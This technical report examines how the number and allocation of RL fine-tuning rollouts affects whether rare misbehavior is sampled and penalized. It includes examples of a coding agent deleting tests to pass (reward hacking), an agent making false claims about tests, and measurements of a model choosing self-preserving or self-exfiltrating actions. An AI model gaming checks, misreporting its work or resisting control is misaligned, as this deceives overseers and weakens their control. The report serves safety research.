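# Allocating rollouts across prompts to surface rare misbehavior during RL fine-tuning

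## Rollouts, groups and the argument to be tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may be a second model trained to imitate human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a program that checks whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make models more capable and to train harmful behavior out of them.

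For each training prompt, the model usually produces several *rollouts*. A rollout is a complete answer or, for a model that works as an agent, a complete sequence of actions. Engineers choose the number of rollouts per prompt, which affects which misbehavior the grader scores. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in ten thousand tries, and training samples eight answers, the grader will almost certainly score only harmless ones. The argument to be tested is that the harmful answer therefore goes unpenalized, and that more rollouts, or a better allocation of them across prompts, would expose it to the grader. This argument rests on several separate claims, and identifying them requires knowing what happens in a training step.

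### One training step

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives a plain account of the procedure, which runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current model samples *G* rollouts for each prompt. *G* is the *group size*, and the *G* rollouts for one prompt form a group.
3. The grader gives every rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for good and 0 for bad.
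4. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of how well the model usually does on that prompt. The difference is the rollout's *advantage*.
5. The optimizer changes the weights, and the next step starts from the changed model.

The rule in the fifth step is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the model under training). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to one line. For a prompt *x*, a rollout *y* and its advantage *A*, the change in the weights θ is

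$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a zero advantage contributes nothing. In a full step, the program averages these terms over all prompts and rollouts, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) shows in its formulas.

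The rule comes from how the model's expected reward changes with its parameters. The exact value is an average over every output the model could give, weighted by probability, so a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance contributes a term with that weight. Nobody can compute that average, so training estimates it from the few rollouts it has drawn. In that estimate, the harmful answer's term is usually missing, and on the rare occasions when the answer is drawn, its weight is far too large. These errors would average out over infinitely many steps, but a real run has only a few hundred or a few thousand.

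### Two ways to compute the advantage

The older of the two methods that matter here is RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, and Kool and colleagues added the leave-one-out baseline in 2019. *Back to Basics* (2024) then made the case for both in RLHF, where the standard method had been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, a critic, to predict rewards. RLOO needs no critic, and this saves memory, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Its baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group:

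$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because a baseline that does not depend on the rollout it is applied to makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used to train its reasoning model R1, also does without a critic. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation *s*:

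$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which stops any single update from moving an answer's probability too far. Both methods give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a long answer with one harmful sentence becomes more or less likely as a whole.

For example, a group might contain four rollouts of a prompt that asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. Three rollouts repair the program and receive a reward of 1. The fourth deletes the test, the grader detects this, and the reward is 0. The group's mean reward is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.5.

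| Rollout | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that repair the program | 1 | 1 − 2/3 = +0.33 | (1 − 0.75) / 0.5 = +0.5 |
| The one that deletes the test | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | (0 − 0.75) / 0.5 = −1.5 |

Either way the deletion takes the largest push in the group, and it is downward. (With GRPO, the penalty on a lone failure grows with the size of the group.)

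Now suppose all four rollouts repair the program. Every reward equals the baseline, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The result is the same whether the model never deletes tests on this prompt or deletes them once in 500 tries. A group produces a signal only if it is a *mixed group*, meaning that its rollouts did not all receive the same reward.

Unmixed groups are common. If each rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, a group of *G* rollouts is unmixed with probability *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*, which is high when *q* is close to 0 or 1. Koyluoglu found that an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters got either all or none of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems. The same mechanism applies to any behavior that the grader marks down, although these figures are for right and wrong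 answers rather than harmful ones.

A group with mixed rewards may also give the update no direct signal about the harm. The rewards can differ because some answers are better written or more accurate, even though none of them is harmful. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyzes this case for rare correct solutions to mathematics problems, which training can overlook in the same way.

### Rare behavior at scale

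How rare is rare? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, supply the quantity that the question needs. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt, for a given model and a given behavior, is the chance that one sampled output shows the behavior:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,y \text{ shows the behavior}\,\right]$$

A single answer either explains how to make chlorine gas or doesn't, but the probability *p* that it does is continuous and can be estimated by sampling the same prompt many times and counting. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, below 0.01. This held even for prompts that the model refuses most of the time. Since *p* depends on the model as well as the prompt, it also changes as training updates the weights.

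Small values of *p* matter because people use these systems so often. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that deployment can involve billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million chance of failure is a large risk. OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, has said that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). If each of them asked one question, and each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of a given failure, the failure would occur about 1,200 times.

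Testing before release will usually not reveal such a failure, because evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries. The chance of at least one failure among *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If the failure rate is one in a million throughout, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one failure. The chance is 63% with a million queries, and a failure is almost certain with a billion. Frequency hardly matters for the high-stakes risks that Jones and colleagues single out, because one failure could be catastrophic.

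### The budget

Training faces much the same mismatch, because rollouts cost money. The *rollout budget* *C* of a run is the total number of rollouts it can afford:

$$C = \text{prompts per step} \times G \times \text{steps}$$

One of Koyluoglu's settings uses eight prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and 250 steps, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. The same 64 rollouts per step could instead be split among sixteen prompts with four rollouts each, or four prompts with sixteen each. The number of prompts is called *breadth* and the number of rollouts per prompt *depth*, and at a fixed budget, increasing one reduces the other. Going from eight rollouts per prompt to 64 without more computing time means using an eighth as many prompts per step or an eighth as many steps.

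Published settings vary. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trains models to call software tools. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) trains them on mathematics problems. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) tests models on mathematics and compares a limited budget with an ample one.

| Work | Prompts per step | Group size *G* | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyluoglu, one of ten settings | 8 | 8 | 64 |
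| *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | 256 | 8 | 2,048 |
| *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, limited | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, ample | 128 | 64 or 128 | 8,192 or 16,384 |
| *Where to Spend Rollouts* | 60 | 32 | 1,920 |

*Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions with the help of a search engine, uses only five rollouts per prompt. Cutting that to three lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which the paper attributes to groups of three often containing no success or no failure. *F-GRPO* treats large groups as too expensive for most practitioners. Ordinary practice is therefore roughly 5 to 32 rollouts per prompt, with 64 and 128 at the high end. All of these runs train problem-solving, and their group sizes reflect what raises accuracy within a reasonable budget. Catching misbehavior might call for different sizes.

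These budgets are tiny for a behavior that occurs once in a million rollouts. If *p* were one in a million on every prompt, Koyluoglu's 16,000 rollouts would contain 0.016 instances on average, or about one instance every sixty such runs. If *p* were one in a thousand, the same run would contain about 16 instances, spread among its 2,000 groups.

### Four premises

Zhao and colleagues write that the probability of a low-reward output is "directly reduced only if it is actually sampled". They add that this problem gets worse as the model improves, because it samples fewer bad outputs and those outputs receive fewer direct corrections. Their remedy is to train a second model to produce bad outputs. A simpler remedy is to sample more rollouts, or to move rollouts to the prompts where bad outputs are likely. The argument for this simpler remedy has four premises.

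1. **At usual group sizes, a rare harmful behavior is mostly absent from the rollouts.** This is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the arithmetic needs inputs: how small *p* is, how often a run returns to the same prompt or to similar ones, and whether the misbehavior is spread evenly over the prompts or concentrated on a few.

2. **Training does not make an absent behavior less likely.** The formula for the update has no term for an answer that nobody sampled. But all the answers share one set of weights, and their probabilities must sum to one. Zhao and colleagues themselves name two indirect routes by which an unsampled answer can lose probability: other answers gain it, or the model generalizes from a penalty on something similar. The premise therefore has to mean that these indirect effects are too weak or too unreliable to count on.

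3. **When the behavior does appear, training makes it less likely.** In the example of the coding agent it does, because the grader noticed the deleted test. A grader that checked only whether any test still failed would have given that rollout a 1 like the others. And if the honest repairs sometimes fail, the deletion scores above the group's average and training makes it *more* likely. This is *reward hacking*: earning a high reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task.

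4. **Adding or moving rollouts is a good way to make the behavior appear.** Extra rollouts do raise the chance of seeing it, so the dispute is over price. The same computing time could pay for more varied prompts, for longer training or for a model that seeks out failures deliberately, and the rollouts have to beat those alternatives.

The first two premises describe a problem and the other two a solution, and they can fail independently. If the second is false, rare behavior may still fade during training even if it is missing from nearly every group. It would be more serious if the third were false, because each additional appearance of the behavior would be another chance to reinforce it.

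The evidence is also uneven. Probability theory settles much of the first premise, but for the rest of the argument, most of the relevant training experiments measured how often a model solved math problems. Applying their results to misbehavior requires a further inference. A rare correct proof and a rare harmful answer are equally easy to miss, but one lucky sample is enough for training to begin making the proof more likely. To suppress the harmful answer, training has to make all its variants less likely, including those that never appeared in a rollout. This report tests the premises in turn, starting with the arithmetic of the first.

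## How often a rare behavior is missing from the rollouts

For a prompt with elicitation probability *p*, the *miss probability* of *n* independently sampled rollouts, meaning the chance that none of them shows the behavior, is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each rollout has a probability *p* = 1/1,000 of showing the behavior, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one instance 0.8% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. Eight times the rollouts increase the chance almost eightfold because the chance of at least one instance in *n* rollouts is close to *np* when *np* is small. A 95% chance of at least one instance requires about 3,000 rollouts, according to the statistical rule of three, which estimates the number of trials needed as roughly 3/*p*.

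| Elicitation probability *p* | Chance that a group of 8 contains an instance | Chance that a group of 64 contains an instance | Rollouts for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.64% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 3,000,000 |

The rule also works in reverse. If *n* rollouts are all clean, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. The exact bound is a little tighter for very small *n*. Even so, eight clean rollouts rule out only values of *p* above 31%, so a clean group of that size is almost no evidence that the behavior is absent.

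### From the group to the run

This supports the first premise, but each update averages over all the groups in its step. A run with 500 steps, 512 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt produces 2,048,000 rollouts. If *p* is 1/1,000 on every prompt, the behavior appears about 2,000 times in the run, or about four times on average in each step of 4,096 rollouts. Although 99.2% of groups don't contain the behavior, all but 1.7% of updates include at least one rollout that does. If *p* is one in a million, the behavior appears about twice in the whole run, and there is a 13% chance that it never appears.

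Some published runs use fewer rollouts than that total, and others use more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trains models on mathematics with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, and the latest checkpoint it uses is from step 500. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to use tools, with 256 prompts per step and five rollouts per prompt for 500 steps. The mathematics runs in *F-GRPO* make ten passes over 39,202 problems, usually with eight rollouts per problem on each pass. The table assumes that *p* is the same for every prompt and stays constant during training.

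| Run | Total rollouts | Expected instances, *p* = 1 in 1,000 | Expected instances, *p* = 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of no instance, *p* = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyluoglu, one of ten settings | 16,000 | 16 | 0.016 | 98% |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, to step 500 | 512,000 | 512 | 0.5 | 60% |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 640 | 0.6 | 53% |
| The example above | 2,048,000 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 13% |
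| *F-GRPO*, ten passes | 3,136,160 | 3,136 | 3.1 | 4% |

If *p* is the same for every prompt, the chance of catching the behavior depends only on the total number of rollouts. 64 rollouts have the same chance whether they all go to one prompt or are split across eight, so larger groups help only if they increase the total. A set of *C* rollouts will usually contain the behavior when *p* is well above 1/*C* and usually miss it when *p* is well below 1/*C*.

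At the opposite extreme, only one prompt elicits the behavior, so only the few rollouts on that prompt can show it. The run in *Knowing When to Ask* draws three quarters of its 170,000 prompts once each, with five rollouts per prompt. If it draws the eliciting prompt and *p* = 1/1,000 there, the chance that at least one of the five rollouts shows the behavior is 0.5%. Ten passes with eight rollouts each, as in *F-GRPO*, raise that chance to 7.7%. Real behaviors lie between these extremes, depending on how unevenly *p* is distributed across prompts.

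The value of *p* also depends on how narrowly one defines the behavior. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MiRL* that if a command-line agent starts every rollout afresh, training on its own rollouts can correct a specific misbehavior only if the identical misbehavior occurs again and the grader detects it. They expect this to take a lot of compute because long command-line sessions vary so much between attempts.

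Their counts suggest that the argument depends mostly on the word "specific". They ran a four-billion-parameter model twice on each of 2,017 tasks, while a larger model corrected wrong steps so that the attempt could continue. The smaller model made 12,746 wrong steps, or roughly three per attempt. Eight kinds of mistake, including false claims about tests, accounted for 52.1% of the wrong steps, and each kind occurred in 6.9% to 46.7% of the tasks. False claims about tests are therefore common, even though a particular claim at a particular point in a task may never recur. Catching one instance of a kind is enough if penalizing it also reduces the others, but a sampling formula can't show whether the penalty generalizes in this way.

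### Appearing in a mixed group

An instance also has to land in a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, to produce a signal. If each rollout succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts is mixed is 1 − *q*^*G* − (1 − *q*)^*G*. Suppose the model always succeeds on a prompt except when it misbehaves, which happens with probability *p*, and the grader counts the misbehavior as a failure. Then *q* = 1 − *p*, and the chance of a mixed group is almost exactly the chance that the misbehavior appears at all, which is 0.8% for *p* = 1/1,000 and a group of eight.

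In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using each problem's solve rate over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The formula predicted that 59% of groups would be unmixed at a group size of four, 44% at eight, 32% at 16, 23% at 32 and 17% at 64. When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were unmixed, close to the predicted 44%. In a simulated training run, the unmixed share rose toward 100% as the simulated model mastered its problems.

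Bay and Yearick also describe 11.2% of the problems as unmixed at every group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts (7.2%) or in none (4.0%). This claim is too strong for rare failures, because a model that succeeds 64 times in a row could still fail up to 4.6% of the time, by the same reasoning as for the eight clean rollouts. A prompt on which the model misbehaves once in a thousand tries would nearly always be among the 7.2%, but a few thousand rollouts would probably produce a mixed group.

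DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward and samples others in their place. If the behavior appears with probability *p* = 1/1,000 per rollout on a prompt the model otherwise always solves, DAPO would discard about 125 groups of eight for each one it kept. This loses no penalties, because the discarded groups don't contain the behavior, but generating them still takes compute.

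Grading errors can also make a group look mixed when every rollout is correct. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates how often this happens if the grader reverses each verdict independently with some small probability. At an error rate of 2%, 15% of all-correct groups of eight look mixed, and at 10%, 57% do. A real failure with *p* = 1/1,000 appears in 0.8% of groups of that size. With a 2% error rate, the grader would wrongly fail about 20 good rollouts for every real instance, whatever the group size. GRPO would give a wrongly failed rollout in a group of eight an advantage of −2.47 and each of the other seven +0.35, the same as if the failure were real. For a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, such as RLOO, these errors add noise in all-correct groups but average out over many steps. To pick out a behavior this rare in a single run, though, the grader's error rate must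 be well below 2%.

### Mixed groups that miss the rare answer

On harder prompts most groups are mixed anyway, because the model often fails for ordinary reasons. *F-GRPO* studies what this means for rare correct solutions. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *q*, and a rare but valid method accounts for a small part *t* of that probability. The chance that a group is mixed and yet contains no example of the rare method, which the paper calls the tail-miss probability, is

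$$(1-t)^G - (q-t)^G - (1-q)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare method. The second removes the groups in which every rollout succeeds by a common method, and the third removes those in which every rollout fails, since neither kind of group is mixed.

The probability that a group is mixed but lacks the rare method is highest at intermediate group sizes. Very small groups are often unmixed, so they give no training signal, and very large ones usually include the rare method. In between, nearly every group is mixed but lacks the rare method, so training favors the common solutions it sampled.

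*F-GRPO* first tests this in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. Almost every correct answer starts with a probability of about 6 in 100,000. The simulation runs for 1,000 steps with group sizes from 2 to 131,072, and only the largest size preserves the correct answers' starting probability.

The language model experiment, which is closer to practice, trains Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems at five group sizes and samples 1,024 answers to each test problem from six benchmarks. Pass@1 is the average chance that one answer is correct. Pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, so it also counts solutions that the model rarely finds. The last column gives the rise in negative log-likelihood per token for 1,263 correct solutions that the untrained model was already unlikely to produce. A higher number means that training made these solutions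 even less likely.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, *G* = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, *G* = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, *G* = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, *G* = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, *G* = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, *G* = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

Pass@1 rises steadily with group size, while pass@256 falls to its lowest point at a group size of eight and then partly recovers, as the formula would suggest. The last row shows the method the paper is named after. It multiplies each group's update by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the share of correct rollouts in the group and γ is an adjustable exponent, 0.5 in this run. Groups with many successes therefore count less. Across three models and three training algorithms, all with groups of eight, the weighting raised pass@256 in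 mathematics by 3.9 points on average.

It is less clear how much of this is due to missed solutions. An ordinary GRPO run with groups of eight and a learning rate about a third lower reached a pass@256 of 69.2, most of the way from 64.1 to 70.3. Smaller updates alone may explain much of the effect, as well as the result at *G* = 2, where fewer groups are mixed and the model changes more slowly.

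A second experiment trained a small network to solve mazes that each had only one accepted route, so there was no rare alternative to lose. GRPO's final pass@256 was 67.3 at a group size of four and 76.9 at 128, with no dip around eight, which fits the formula. But with γ = 0.5, the weighting improved results at every group size in the mazes too, so it must do something besides protect rare alternatives.

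### The same formula for a rare bad answer

*F-GRPO* does not deal with misbehavior, but the same counting works for it. What follows is a derivation made here, not a result from the paper. Let *t* now be the probability of a rare bad answer that receives a reward of 0, like any ordinary failure, and let *q* again be the probability of success. The chance that a group is mixed but does not contain the bad answer is

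$$(1-t)^G - q^G - (1-q-t)^G$$

As before, the formula starts with the groups in which no rollout gives the bad answer, then subtracts those in which all rollouts succeed and those in which all fail in ordinary ways. If the model solves a prompt half the time (*q* = 0.5) and gives the bad answer once in a hundred rollouts (*t* = 0.01), the three possible outcomes are as follows.

| Group size *G* | Contains the bad answer | Mixed, without the bad answer | Unmixed, without the bad answer |
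|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 91.6% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 72.5% | under 0.1% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 27.6% | under 0.1% |

The middle column peaks at a group size of seven, close to the sizes most developers use. At a group size of eight, more than 90% of groups change the model without containing the bad answer.

The peak can be harmful when the rare answer is a correct solution, because a correct method that goes unsampled can lose probability to the common ones. If a rare bad answer lost probability in the same way, that would be an improvement, so whether these groups do any harm depends on what happens to the probability of unsampled answers. The chance of catching the bad answer, in the first column of percentages, always rises with group size, so no intermediate size is worse than a smaller one.

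The remedy in *F-GRPO* could also weaken the penalty that a safety-minded developer wants. When a model does well on a prompt, a rare misbehavior will typically be the one failure in a group of successes, and the weighting shrinks those groups most. With seven successes out of eight, *s* is 7/8, so an exponent of 1 cuts the penalty on the lone failure to one eighth, and the exponent of 0.5 cuts it to about a third. In a group of 64 with one failure, an exponent of 1 would cut it to one sixty-fourth.

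## How misbehavior is spread over prompts and how it can be estimated

Two different pools of training prompts can have the same average misbehavior rate of 0.1%. In an *even pool*, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. In a *concentrated pool*, 1% of the prompts have an elicitation probability of 10%, and the other 99% never elicit the behavior. Later examples use the concentrated pool.

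Suppose each pool holds 10,000 prompts and the model answers every prompt eight times. Both pools yield about 80 instances of the behavior in 80,000 rollouts. These fall in about 80 different groups in the even pool but only about 57 in the concentrated pool, because each of the 100 eliciting prompts has a 57% chance of producing the behavior at least once in eight answers, and some do so two or three times.

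A bad rollout is also much more informative in the concentrated pool. A prompt that has produced one there has a 10% chance of producing another on each further rollout, whereas in the even pool it is no more likely to do so than any other prompt. This affects how best to split a fixed budget between more prompts and more rollouts per prompt, and how useful it is to move rollouts toward prompts that have already produced misbehavior.

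An evaluation that samples one answer per prompt can't distinguish the pools, because a randomly drawn prompt has a 0.1% chance of yielding a bad answer in either. Telling them apart requires sampling the same prompts repeatedly.

### Measured spreads

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) did this for 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. They first generated one answer to each request by having the model choose its top-ranked token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request, and a judge model marked the harmful ones. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals.

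| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests in 10,000 tries each, so by the rule of three, each of those requests has an elicitation probability below about 0.03%. The other 18% accounted for all the harmful answers observed, even though every request asked for something harmful.

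A request's wording matters as much as its subject. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. They found that rewriting could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A training pool that covers each subject in a single wording could easily miss the wordings that elicit the behavior.

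These were harmful requests, though, and most RL training prompts are ordinary tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also tests its models on selected prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine categories have figures from both sources, and six of them are as follows.

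| Category | Rate in ordinary use | Rate on selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.063% | 21.0% |
| Hate | 0.039% | 5.7% |
| Violence | 0.014% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.004% | 1.3% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.011% | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.005% | 0.0% |

Harassment was about 330 times as common on the selected prompts as in ordinary use, and violent content about 1,200 times. This pattern looks much more like the concentrated pool than the even one. In the last two rows, however, GPT-5.4 produced no such content on the selected prompts but still did so in ordinary use, so a list of past failures does not cover all the current ones.

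A measured rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also stress this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated how often models produce runaway or endlessly repetitive answers, and their estimates for the same model varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. A rate measured in deployment may be a poor guide to the rate on a training pool of mathematics problems.

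### What a clean sample rules out

Often the only data are *n* rollouts, none of them bad. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because if *p* were that high, the chance of seeing no bad rollouts, (1 − *p*)^*n*, would be about 5%.

The bound applies to different quantities depending on how the rollouts were spread over prompts. If 3,000 clean rollouts all came from one prompt, that prompt's elicitation probability is probably below 0.1%, but we learn nothing about any other prompt. If they came from 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, one each, the bound applies to the pool's average elicitation probability. That average can be just under 0.1% even if the model misbehaves a tenth of the time on nearly 1% of the prompts.

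Small rollout groups also miss prompts that elicit misbehavior. In the concentrated pool, an eliciting prompt has a 43% chance of producing no misbehavior in eight rollouts, so one pass would miss about 43 of the 100 eliciting prompts. Detecting each of them with 95% probability takes 29 rollouts per prompt.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best guess. Williams and colleagues need a usable rate even for categories with no sightings, so they estimate it as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) for *K* instances in *N* samples. With no instances in 3,000 samples, this estimate is about one in 6,000, while the rule only excludes rates above one in 1,000.

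Detecting a kind of misbehavior that was not defined in advance takes more than one sighting. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind once it appeared ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about one in 35,000, or 20 expected instances. For a single known behavior, where one sighting is enough, the rule of three would give about one in 230,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives the method's practical lower limit as one in 200,000 messages.

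All these calculations assume a fixed model, so clean rollouts from step 50 of a training run are weak evidence of how the model will behave on the same prompt at step 500.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer who has sampled 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 would be. Jones and colleagues built a method to forecast this. They distinguish three kinds of risk, whose values differ in the two pools. The figures below are for 1,000 randomly drawn queries.

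| Risk | Definition | Even pool | Concentrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the queries | 0.1% | 10% |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, here 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one instance when the model answers each query once | 63% | 63% |

All three quantities follow from one function, *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The highest elicitation probability among *n* queries should be near *Q*(*n*). The behavior frequency above a threshold is 1/*n*, where *n* is the value that makes *Q*(*n*) equal to the threshold. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured distribution for ordinary queries and the forecast for extreme ones.

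The difficulty is that *Q*(100,000) lies beyond anything in a sample of 1,000. The forecast reaches it in five steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, compute *S*, the share of evaluation queries that score at least as high.
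4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through those ten points. The slope *a* is negative.
5. Set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert the score back with *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives the straight line in step 4.

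On this line, each tenfold increase in queries divides −ln *p*, and so −log₁₀ *p*, by the same factor. Suppose *Q*(100) is one in a million and *Q*(1,000) is one in ten thousand. Then −log₁₀ *p* falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The next two tenfold increases take it to 2.67 and 1.78, so a risk that looks negligible in the evaluation set is forecast to reach about one in 460 at 10,000 queries and one in 60 at 100,000.

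For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 hazardous substances. Jones and colleagues split them into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared forecasts with the measured values. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores (equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −ln *p*), so the forecast depended mainly on ordinary queries rather than on the ten highest scores.

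A second test measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions in multiple-choice questions, under different system prompts. Self-exfiltration means the model copies its own weights or important information elsewhere. The forecast errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
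|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, hazardous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, hazardous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, hazardous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method does best in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more. More reassuringly, it underestimated the worst-query risk for hazardous substances in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues pooled the multiple-choice answers over sets of ten questions.

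For most of the hazardous-substance results, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model, but a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues criticize the method for relying on such handcrafted stand-ins. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the evaluation set would remain the worst. This check is the most relevant result for training, because the grader there scores whole answers.

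They also used the forecasts to allocate computation, by predicting whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the worse query for the same money. The forecasts picked correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the true difference exceeded a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time.

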